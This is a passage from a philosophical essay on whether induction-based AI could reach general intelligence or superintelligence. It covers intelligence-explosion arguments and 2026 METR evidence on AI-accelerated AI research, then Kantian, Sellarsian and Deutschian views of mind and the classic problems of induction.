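This preserves the argument for an intelligence explosion but doesn't show that the explosion would produce superintelligence. Improvements in AI research ability would also have to improve the machine's other abilities, and a machine might become extraordinarily good at training neural networks while remaining a poor diplomat. Whether these abilities improve together is an empirical question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will keep some advantages for as long as human and AI architectures differ. This prediction goes beyond their argument, since a machine could have an odd mix of strengths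 and weaknesses and still be better than us even at the things it does worst.

### Whether the growth would last

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. It disputes only the assumptions about growth. The paper is a useful test of Negarestani's claim because it does not challenge the thin concept.

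His main targets are Chalmers and Bostrom. Bostrom models the speed of progress as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose that the system does the work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with equal times between doublings. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so intelligence would approach infinity within two years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's own example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown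 a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took an eighteenfold increase in research between 1971 and 2014, which means that recalcitrance was rising on Bostrom's own model.

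Thorstad thinks this is normal, because researchers find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. New chip factories, mines and power stations take time to build however clever their designers are, and transistors are already so small that the laws of physics make it difficult to shrink them further.

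Thorstad objects that Chalmers rests the proportionality thesis on a single example. Chalmers compared Turing, whose designs led to the computer, with an average person, whose designs would have led to nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers only one moment at the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison is also about skill at design, which many people more intelligent than Turing lacked.

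These are strong objections to the claim that an explosion is certain, but weaker reasons to think that it won't happen, because growth can speed up even as research gets harder. Suppose that every time AI doubles in quality, the next doubling takes twice as much research. If the better AI also does three times as much research per month, the next doubling takes two-thirds as long. The doublings then take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on, and any number of them would fit into three years. If the better AI does only one and a half times as much research per month, they take 12, 16 and 21 months, and progress slows down. Thorstad replies to optimists that ideas get harder to find because of the nature of the problems, whoever is working on them. That seems right, but it only shows that each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress slows down only if the research needed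 also grows faster than the amount AI can do per month.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential growth in computing power has led at best to linear growth in performance. He cites ratings in chess and Go, and progress in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The ratings illustrate Lewis's point about scales. A chess player rated 400 points above her opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and the concept of intelligence does not determine which of the two to plot.

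He then challenges optimists to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially, and says that nobody has done so.

### The pace of progress in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since produced a good candidate. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR calls this the model's time horizon. METR (2026) reported in January that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November the doubling time was about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

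The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year at the older pace and tenfold at the newer one. Thorstad had argued that ordinary exponential growth would usually be too slow for an intelligence explosion, since a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At the newer pace, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and would grow that much in three years.

The meaning of a thousandfold increase is less clear. A horizon of 27,000 hours is about thirteen years of full-time work, and METR (2026) itself warned in January against speculating about horizons of months or years. All the tasks in the set it was discussing were self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. Reasonable ways of extending the set to longer tasks could also give quite different trends.

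METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about the feedback loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of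 that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

So machines now speed up the improvement of machines, as Good predicted, although people still do part of the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who models the economics of AI, considers what this implies about an intelligence explosion. He divides the loop into three stages: better AI does more research, more research labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. Computing power matters at the second stage because researchers also need it to run experiments. If a shortage of experiments limited progress as tightly as some economists believed, extra labour from AI would have made little difference. Davidson concludes that a doubling of speed rules this view out.

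He still thinks a shortage of computing power could plausibly limit progress a little later. He now considers an explosion moderately more likely than he did before, but still calls it "far from inevitable". He also expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if the loop did not keep accelerating.

This evidence weakens Thorstad's case. At least one relevant ability has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has fallen, while the best-known bottleneck has not yet prevented a large acceleration. The evidence should also make an intelligence explosion seem less extraordinary, which matters because Thorstad opens by arguing that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.

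But his central point still holds: no one has shown that rapid growth would last while intelligence rose by many orders of magnitude. He never denied that AI could improve quickly for a while, and a year of acceleration is local evidence, just as Turing's success was. His example is the world's population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

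The evidence is also concentrated in work that a computer can check automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where automatic checking suits training by trial and error. METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. If models' abilities on such tasks lag far behind, there could be an explosion in AI research without a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least for some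 time.

Even those who draw the most dramatic conclusions from METR's assessment state them conditionally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but lists ways it might not happen: the estimates could be wrong, progress could hit a bottleneck, the companies could decide to stop, or others could stop them. The last two are defeaters in Chalmers's sense.

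### Where the claim of inevitability comes from

Some people have claimed that superintelligence is certain. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini 2025) traces this claim to a view about the history of technology. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that we could be more certain of a technological singularity, a point at which accelerating progress transforms human life, than of the process that would bring it about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later argued that a "Law of Accelerating Returns" makes the singularity certain. He accepted that each technology eventually levels off, but thought that one that improves faster always replaces it, so that overall progress stays exponential. He traced this pattern back to the Big Bang and called the singularity our "destiny".

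Fisher and Severini contrast this with Bostrom's more cautious position in 2009, when he thought that technological trends would probably continue and that superintelligence was probably feasible, but that neither was guaranteed.

They are just as critical of sceptics who rely on a favourite growth curve. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has argued with Kurzweil for years, holds that growth under competition always levels off. He once fitted a curve of this kind to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population. In the United States, adoption is now around 92% and still rising.

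Negarestani thinks that optimists and pessimists disagree because they have different concepts of rationality, while Fisher and Severini think that much of the disagreement is about how technology develops. Their explanation fits the dispute over inevitability better, because Kurzweil applied his law to molecules and microchips as well as to minds, so it can hardly depend on what he thought rationality was. But Fisher and Severini go too far in suggesting that such disagreements may never be answerable. METR's measurements already provide evidence about whether AI research is speeding up, even if they can't show how long any speedup will last.

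Fisher and Severini also describe how a belief in inevitability can help make itself true. Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligence would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build it first. If powerful companies and governments believe this, each has a reason to hurry to build it before its rivals do. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough of these companies and governments believed it was. AGI would then have depended on people's beliefs, so it would not have been inevitable from the start.

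One can also hold the thin concept without accepting the forecast. Thorstad grants that machines may reach roughly human-level general intelligence but rejects the intelligence explosion, and his position is consistent with the thin concept. Someone with a thick concept could still accept every premise about growth. If a machine with understanding, judgement and care were better than people at designing machines of its own kind, Good's argument would apply to it too. The thin concept makes it easier to believe that the process can start, because it requires less of the first machine. The claim that superintelligence is inevitable needs the further premises that the growth will last, that it will extend to virtually all abilities, and that nobody will stop it.

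## Views that keep a demanding concept and still allow artificial minds

If functionalism is right, the abilities that a thick concept of rationality requires do not depend on what a system is made of, so a machine could in principle have them. This view lets Negarestani reject the pessimists' conclusion while keeping a concept of rationality almost as demanding as theirs. The physicist David Deutsch also has a demanding concept, but he argues from the theory of computation that AGI is possible. Neither thinks that building better predictors is enough to produce an AGI.

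### Hard and soft parochialism

In his draft talk, Negarestani asks whether an AGI should mirror human beings or diverge from them. He thinks it should diverge if "human" means a particular kind of body or way of experiencing the world, but mirror them if "human" means a set of abilities. These abilities include deliberately changing oneself, weighing values, acting on objective knowledge that one can go on deepening, and dealing with others through negotiation, persuasion "or even threat and plotting". He calls this functional mirroring, meaning that the machine can do what people can do, though its structure may be completely different.

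Negarestani contrasts this with "hard parochialism", his name for the optimists' approach. Hard parochialists collect basic abilities that are common in nature, such as solving problems, and expect enough of them to add up to general intelligence. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019), a critical review of Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), applies the term to pessimists as well. The wider use makes sense because Negarestani traces both camps to the same narrow picture of the human.

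Negarestani considers functional mirroring, a form of "soft parochialism", necessary but insufficient. An engineer who copies human abilities may also copy human peculiarities and mistake them for things that any mind needs. These peculiarities may come from our nervous system, the grammar of our languages, our habits of scientific theorising, or our economic and political arrangements. Negarestani therefore wants a second project to run alongside AGI research. It would separate what any mind needs from what is accidental to humans, explore how the accidental features could vary, and eventually build systems with new abilities.

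His main example is the direction of time. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why entropy, a measure of disorder, increases. Molecules have far more disordered arrangements than ordered ones, so a gas will almost certainly become more disordered. But this argument only counts arrangements, which doesn't depend on the direction of time, so it gives us just as much reason to expect that entropy was higher in the past, which it was not. Boltzmann later suggested that "past" and "future" might be like "up" and "down", which point in different directions at different places on Earth. On this view, living things anywhere in the universe would call the direction of lower entropy the past.

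If Boltzmann was right, an engineer who built our sense of time into an AGI might be copying a feature of our viewpoint. But it is hard to imagine how an agent could remember and plan without a sense of before and after. Negarestani himself gives the imaginary automaton in his book a sense of succession at the first stage.

### Kant, Sellars and Brandom

The project of finding out what any mind needs comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant asked what a mind must do to experience objects at all, rather than a confusion of sensations. He described three operations, which he called syntheses:

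- In apprehension, the mind gives its impressions places in space and time, which makes them distinct from one another.
- In reproduction, it carries earlier impressions over to later ones and so forms a stable image.
- In recognition, it brings these impressions under a concept as impressions of one object.

Negarestani compares the concept to the picture that guides someone building a Lego robot, because the picture determines which blocks belong together as parts of one thing. He treats Kant's account as a rough specification for a machine, since it describes the tasks and leaves open what carries them out. But Kant thought the basic structure of experience was fixed, whereas Negarestani follows Hegel in thinking that minds can revise it.

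In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her mental state in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, rather than only describing it. A sensation can cause a belief, but that does not by itself justify the belief.

One of Sellars's examples shows what it takes to make an assertion and be answerable for it. John works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. He picks up a tie and says it is green. A friend takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue. John is puzzled, because he knows ties do not change colour when taken outside. He eventually learns that the new lighting is misleading, and inside the shop he now says only that a tie looks green.

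Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He described conversation as a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which people keep track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to say. By asserting that the tie is green, John

- commits himself to its being coloured;
- rules out its being blue;
- gives other people permission to rely on his word, for instance when they choose a shirt to go with the tie;
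- takes on the responsibility of defending the claim if someone challenges it, or else withdrawing it.

A parrot that has learned to squawk "green" at green things may tell colours apart as well as John does. But on Brandom's account it has not asserted anything, because it does none of these four things. The same is true of a colour sensor connected to a loudspeaker. However, the list does not mention neurons or a living body, so the account does not rule out a machine that could do all four.

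*The Child Is the Parent of the Geist* (Moynihan 2019), a sympathetic review of Negarestani's book, emphasises that no collection of facts about what people do can establish what they ought to do. If the correct use of "green" were simply however John used the word, he could not have been wrong about the tie.

Discussing AI in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom asked whether an algorithm could build the ability to use language from simpler abilities, each of which a creature without language could have. He doubted it, mainly because people who learn something new must work out which of their other beliefs to reconsider. When John finds out about the shop's lighting, he has to reconsider the other ties he has looked at there, but not the price of silk. He must also ignore countless irrelevant changes. Fodor made up the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his fridge is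 on, so switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon. Brandom argued that only language users can think of such properties, so the skill of ignoring the right ones cannot be one of the simpler abilities from which language is built.

This is a version of the frame problem, but Brandom did not conclude that artificial minds are impossible. He thought new abilities can also develop out of simpler ones through training, as they do in children, and that this need not follow an algorithm. Machine learning makes his distinction less clear, because a neural network acquires its abilities through training but exercises them by running an algorithm made up of simple arithmetic. If such a network could give and ask for reasons, an algorithm would have built up language from simpler abilities after all, even though nobody had worked out how.

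### An automaton that learns to speak

*Intelligence and Spirit* contains a long thought experiment about bringing up an artificial mind. In Le's summary, it begins with an automaton that has sensors and a few built-in goals. The automaton can follow a grey shape moving behind a bush and towards a black shape, but it has no concept of a monkey or a monolith. Negarestani names it Kanzi, after a bonobo known for learning artificial languages. He gives it a device for making sounds and places it with two automata that can already talk. Their reports sometimes contradict its impressions, so Kanzi learns to distinguish how things seem from how they are, much as John did in the tie shop.

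Kanzi also has to learn more than a set of labels. An animal's alarm call occurs when predators are present, but it does not specify which predator is coming or where it is. To express such things, Kanzi has to break its continuous noises into separate sounds that mean nothing by themselves but can be combined in many ways. It can then say that the grey thing was over there and is now next to the black one.

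Negarestani concludes that a mind needs a community and a shared language. According to Moynihan, Negarestani thinks human-level intelligence will probably arise again only in a system of several interacting agents.

The thought experiment does not establish this, because a solitary automaton might also discover its mistakes. It could look at the same tie in two different lights and find that one of its beliefs led to bad predictions. Negarestani could reply that such an automaton would only have replaced one expectation with another, without judging that the first was wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar problem about a language that only one person could understand, in which whatever seemed right to that person would be right. But a failed prediction gives the automaton a check that does not depend on what seems right to it. Other speakers would certainly help it find mistakes, but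 it is less clear that their help is necessary.

Kanzi's education leaves out emotion, which some pessimists would consider a fatal omission. At the book's launch in 2018, Negarestani's editor, Mackay, asked him whether a real intelligence might need to dream, or need something like sexuality. Negarestani answered that people were turning their own ignorance into vague demands on machines. He said we cannot expect a machine to show emotion if we do not know what emotion consists of. This is a reasonable answer to Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. But the same argument also applies to some of the abilities Negarestani requires, since weighing values is not much better understood than emotion.

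### Deutsch on explanation and computation

David Deutsch thinks that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he says that a good explanation is hard to vary without ruining it. In a Greek myth, by contrast, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. We could replace Demeter's sadness with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the story would explain winter just as well. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets less direct sunlight for part of the year. We cannot change the tilt in this explanation without getting the seasons wrong. It also implies that Australia has summer during the Greek winter, which nobody could have learned by watching the weather in Greece.

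Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper in regarding induction as a myth. Popper held that people guess theories and then look for mistakes in them, rather than deriving them from observations. In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay in Aeon, Deutsch recalled seeing thousands of dates, all in years beginning with 19. He was not surprised when the 19 changed to 20, because he knew how calendars work.

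This example does not refute the inductivists, because Solomonoff's predictor would give considerable weight to a short program that counts upwards in ordinary numbers, and this program also predicts the change. But Deutsch also denies that a correct prediction is an explanation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment without explaining it. Given the design of a spaceship, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode, but not how to prevent this, so engineers would still have to think of a better design. An inductivist could answer that a machine with such an oracle could test one design after another until it found a good one. This would work with unlimited time, but there are so many possible spaceships that a real machine would need some way of guessing which ones were worth testing.

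Deutsch's argument that AGI is possible does not depend on any of this. In 1985 he proposed that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so given enough time and memory, some program could do everything a brain does, including creating explanations. Ordinary computers are already universal apart from their limited speed and memory. Deutsch therefore thinks that we lack a philosophical understanding of how people create explanations, and that more computing power or data will not make up for it.

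Penrose would reject this argument because he thinks the physics of the brain is not computable. A proof by a simulated mathematician is still a proof, so Searle's objection to simulated understanding does not affect the argument.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone can find it. It also does not show that engineers must first understand how people create explanations, since a machine might acquire the ability in training.

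Deutsch and Negarestani both think that rational beings must be able to criticise their beliefs. But Deutsch thinks a single mind can both make guesses and criticise them. If Deutsch is right, criticism by other minds is a good way to correct errors, but Negarestani is wrong to treat it as a condition of having a mind.

### The Apperception Engine

The computer scientist Richard Evans has tried to turn part of Kant's theory into a working program. He named it the Apperception Engine, after Kant's word for combining one's perceptions into a single experience. Evans and his colleagues described it in *Making Sense of Sensory Input* (2021).

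The engine takes in a series of sensor readings, some of which may be missing. A small example has two sensors, a and b, each of which can be on or off:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| **b** | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

The engine searches for a theory that explains the readings. A theory specifies the objects, their starting states, and the rules they follow. In this case, each sensor cycles through three hidden states. It is on in states 1 and 2 and off in state 3. If a starts in state 2 and b in state 1, the theory fits every reading. It also fills in the gaps, with a off at time 5, b off at time 9, and both on at time 10.

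Many other theories would fit the same readings, including one that simply lists them. The engine accepts only theories that meet four conditions inspired by Kant:

- **Spatial unity:** relations connect all the objects, directly or through other objects, so that they belong to one world.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property or relation belongs to a set of alternatives that exclude one another, such as "on" and "off".
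- **Static unity:** the state of the world at each moment obeys the theory's rules and constraints.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules link each state to the next, and whatever they do not change stays the same.

The condition on concepts is similar to Brandom's point that calling a tie green rules out its being blue. The condition on time includes the default assumption that the robot with the cup needed in the frame problem.

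The engine then searches for the shortest theory that meets all four conditions. Evans and his colleagues tested the engine on simple rhythms and nursery tunes, on objects that pass behind one another, and on readings that combine several senses. They also tested it on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules, and on sequence puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It had to predict later readings, work out earlier ones and fill in missing ones. It did much better than the neural networks they compared it with, and about as well as people on the sequence puzzles.

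In these tests, someone had already turned the input into symbols such as "a is off". In *Making Sense of Raw Input* (2021), Evans and another group of colleagues added a neural network that learns to turn raw data into symbols. The combined system could use images to learn how the puzzle game Sokoban works.

The Apperception Engine shows that engineers can make some of Kant's conditions precise, and that these conditions help a machine learn from very little data. But an inductivist could welcome this result. The engine's search for the shortest theory is similar to Solomonoff's method of prediction, and the Kantian conditions serve as an inductive bias that narrows the search. Evans and his colleagues also measured the engine's success by how well it predicted readings and filled in missing ones, which is a thin standard. The engine brings its readings under concepts, as Kant's third synthesis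 requires, but it cannot defend a theory when someone challenges it, which Sellars and Brandom considered essential to rationality.

### Whether functional mirroring can be tested

Reviewers of *Intelligence and Spirit* have doubted whether engineers could put its programme into practice. Triple Ampersand's *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) praises the book's account of language as a kind of computation, in which meaning develops through exchanges between speakers. But the review asks exactly how normative judgements emerge. Their emergence is the most important step in Kanzi's education, because Kanzi begins with mere reactions and must learn to make judgements that can be right or wrong.

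Triple Ampersand also criticises the book's treatment of undecidability, the fact that for some kinds of yes-or-no question no program can give the right answer in every case. This gap is awkward for the book's argument because undecidability, like Gödel's closely related theorems, limits the artificial minds Negarestani proposes as much as purely inductive ones.

*Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit* is an introduction to Negarestani's book by a reader who was still working through it. The reader is excited by the book's attempt to formalise a point of view that belongs to no particular place or time, but is unsure whether the attempt is workable, and notes that the book contains little about deep learning.

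In his discussion with Mackay, Negarestani says that computers can capture the human ability to use concepts, but that how to do it is still an open question. He expects this to take many different models, because no single specialised algorithm could do the job. He compares the mind to a metal beam, whose "hardness" means one thing for the whole beam and another for its crystals, so an engineer has to ask about hardness at a particular scale. Negarestani takes this ideal of replacing vague concepts with more precise ones from Carnap.

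By this standard, functional mirroring is still too vague to test. It might only mean that a machine behaves as people do when they give reasons. The tie shop suggests a test for this. One could ask a machine whether a green tie is coloured and whether it could also be blue, then tell it about the lighting and see whether it withdraws its claim. But a program could pass a short test by looking up stored answers. If functional mirroring also requires the right internal organisation, Negarestani would have to specify that organisation, and he does not do so in his list of abilities.

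Philosophers also have difficulty telling which human features are necessary for a mind, because human beings are the only clear example of general intelligence they have been able to study. Kant thought that Euclid's geometry was built into the way we experience space, and that we could therefore know it was true of everything we perceive. Einstein's theory of gravity later described physical space with a different geometry. Negarestani can treat this as a successful example of the kind of revision he recommends, but it also shows how easily a philosopher can mistake a familiar feature for a necessary one.

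A single counterexample would refute Negarestani's claim that a mind needs a community of speakers. If engineers built a machine that had all the abilities on his list but had never belonged to such a community, he would have to give up the claim or explain which ability the machine lacked.

### Land's defence of inhuman intelligence

Nick Land, a philosopher who strongly influenced Negarestani's early work, expects artificial intelligence to leave human reason behind. Le reads *Intelligence and Spirit* as a long argument against Land, and defends Land with an example from his own writing, the digital currency Bitcoin. A public ledger called the blockchain records all Bitcoin transactions, and computers on the network automatically reject any attempt to spend the same coin twice, so nobody has to discuss whether a payment is genuine. Le concludes that giving and asking for reasons is only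 one kind of intelligence, and not the best one. On this view, Negarestani mistakes a human peculiarity for something that every mind needs.

Bitcoin is a poor example, however. In August 2010 somebody exploited a bug to create about 184 billion bitcoins, although the currency's design allowed only 21 million, and the ledger accepted them. Within hours, programmers had released corrected software, and users switched to it and abandoned the version of the ledger that contained the new coins. They could do this because they distinguished between what the system had accepted and what it should have accepted. Moynihan similarly argues that game-playing programs have purposes only because people assess what they do.

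Le has a better argument when he turns to neural networks, whose complex behaviour does not come from symbolic rules. He also points out that Negarestani himself thinks general intelligence combines several methods of reasoning. If so, other combinations might produce minds very different from ours.

Negarestani had already criticised Land at the book's launch, a few months before Le's article appeared. In his conversation with Mackay, he warns that separating intelligence from rational agents may lead us to treat any natural process as intelligent. He also accuses Land of inconsistency. Land thinks that capitalism drives the growth of intelligence by itself, but he also cares which political arrangements people choose. Those choices should not matter if the process does not need them. This is a good objection to Land's politics, but it does not show that an inhuman intelligence is impossible.

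Moynihan offers a more general argument against Land. He accepts that there are probably many more possible kinds of intelligence than the human one, but argues that anyone who talks about them must be able to tell correct claims from incorrect ones, and therefore relies on the norms that Land wants to leave behind. This shows that people who discuss other kinds of minds rely on those norms, but not that the minds themselves must.

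Negarestani could give a simpler answer about AGI. People can make assertions and defend them, and an AGI can by definition do at least what people can do, so it must be able to do this too. The definition does not require an AGI to acquire the ability in a community, as Kanzi does. It also allows for machines of the kind Land imagines, which might be better than people at most tasks and still be unable to give a reason for anything. Such machines would not count as AGIs, however powerful they were.

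## Whether induction alone could produce general intelligence

Negarestani's main argument against the inductivists is that induction alone is not enough for general intelligence. In Glass Bead he builds it from four problems: David Hume's problem of justifying inferences about the unobserved, a related problem about memory, Nelson Goodman's problem about which patterns to project into the future, and Putnam's proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. All four are genuine. The dispute is about whether they count against induction in particular, and whether they limit what a machine could do or only what anyone could prove about it.

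### Hume's problem and the reliability of memory

Hume asked what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. We expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far and we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. We can't prove this assumption by deduction, because supposing that the sun will not rise involves no contradiction. Pointing out that the future has always resembled the past so far doesn't help either, because that argument already relies on the assumption.

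Appealing to probability does not solve the problem of induction. If "probable" means "frequent so far", we still need a reason to expect the frequency to continue. Carnap's degree of confirmation is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, but we cannot learn what will happen from logic alone. In an imaginary conversation that Negarestani borrows from the philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, Carnap says it is rational to use a method with a higher probability of success in the long run. Hume asks why anyone should be rational in Carnap's sense, since there are infinitely many ways to define confirmation, and therefore rationality.

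Some inductivists think Solomonoff solved the problem of induction. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* discusses Hume's argument and then credits Solomonoff with a "perfect" theory of induction. But Solomonoff's convergence theorem itself relies on an assumption about unobserved data, that it comes from the same computable process as the observed data.

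So Hume's problem remains, but it concerns justification. A machine could correctly predict the sunrise every morning even if nobody could prove in advance that its predictions would stay correct, and people are in the same position. Nor is the problem specific to induction, since Negarestani states it in a general form, that no inference both adds to the content of its premises and guarantees a true conclusion. Abduction adds content but gives no guarantee, and deduction adds nothing, so a mind that used all three would still have no guarantee that its predictions were true.

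Negarestani adds that inductivists take their records of the past for granted. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have come into existence five minutes ago, with people who "remembered" a wholly unreal past. Nothing that happens now could disprove this. The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker have restated the paradox in terms of physics. In their example, someone looks at a partly deflated ball and remembers that it was fully inflated earlier. The state of her nervous system is compatible with more than one state of the rest of the universe, and in some of these the ball was never inflated.

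This matters less to prediction than Negarestani suggests. A world that is five minutes old and one that is billions of years old can have the same future, so a predictor does not have to choose between them. It needs accurate records only where mistakes would affect its predictions, and it can look for mistakes by comparing records. If all the records were false in a consistent way, comparing them would not reveal the mistakes, but people would have the same problem.

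### Goodman's "grue"

Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same evidence supports conflicting predictions. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some date, say 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first observed from 2050 on.

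Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Suppose that "bleen" means the reverse of "grue": blue if observed before 2050, and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen". Goodman concluded that we project "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, and that no formal feature distinguishes it from "grue". Negarestani infers that a machine with a purely formal method of induction could not tell lawlike patterns from patterns like grue.

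Inductivists can appeal to a formal feature, the length of a program. On an ordinary computer, the program for "always green" is shorter than the program for a colour that changes on a certain date. But on a computer with "grue" and "bleen" among its basic instructions, the program for "always green" would be longer.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a mathematical example of the same problem. A function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We have seen that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 gives 0. But the three observations also fit the function

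x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. This function turns 0 into 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 has equally many functions on its side.

A predictor that starts with a bad language can still recover. Suppose its mixture includes grue-like hypotheses for many dates, and "always green" starts with a share of only 1/1,000. The bound from the short proof of convergence limits its total error to ln(1,000), or about 6.9. It might confidently expect blue emeralds in 2050 and again on several later dates, but it could make only about seven such mistakes. Goodman's problem therefore shows that a learner needs some preferences before it sees any data. People have such preferences too, since children don't need to be persuaded that emeralds aren't grue.

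### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's 1963 argument was aimed at Carnap. Putnam wanted an ideal method of prediction to meet two conditions:

- It eventually learns any computable pattern, so that from some point on it always gives the correct next case a probability above 0.5.
- It is itself computable.

A machine that met both conditions would be a universal learning machine. Putnam thought the first condition was reasonable because scientists could eventually discover any computable pattern, for example that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law.

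Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions. The proof is short:

1. Take any computable method that gives a probability for the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s.
2. Compute the probability it gives to a 1.
3. If this is more than 0.5, write a 0. Otherwise, write a 1.
4. Show the method this digit and go back to step 2.

The resulting sequence is computable because the method is computable and the other steps are trivial. But the method never gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.5, so it never learns the pattern. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after similar proofs in which one changes every entry along the diagonal of a table.

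Laplace's rule shows how this works. It gives the next 1 a probability of (ones seen + 1)/(cases seen + 2).

| Digits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 |

The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... alternates forever. A child would soon notice the pattern, but Laplace's rule can't capture it, because the rule counts the digits and ignores their order. It assigns each 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, and the successive 0s probabilities of 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, which approach 1/2. After a million digits, its predictions are still almost the same as they would be for tosses of a fair coin.

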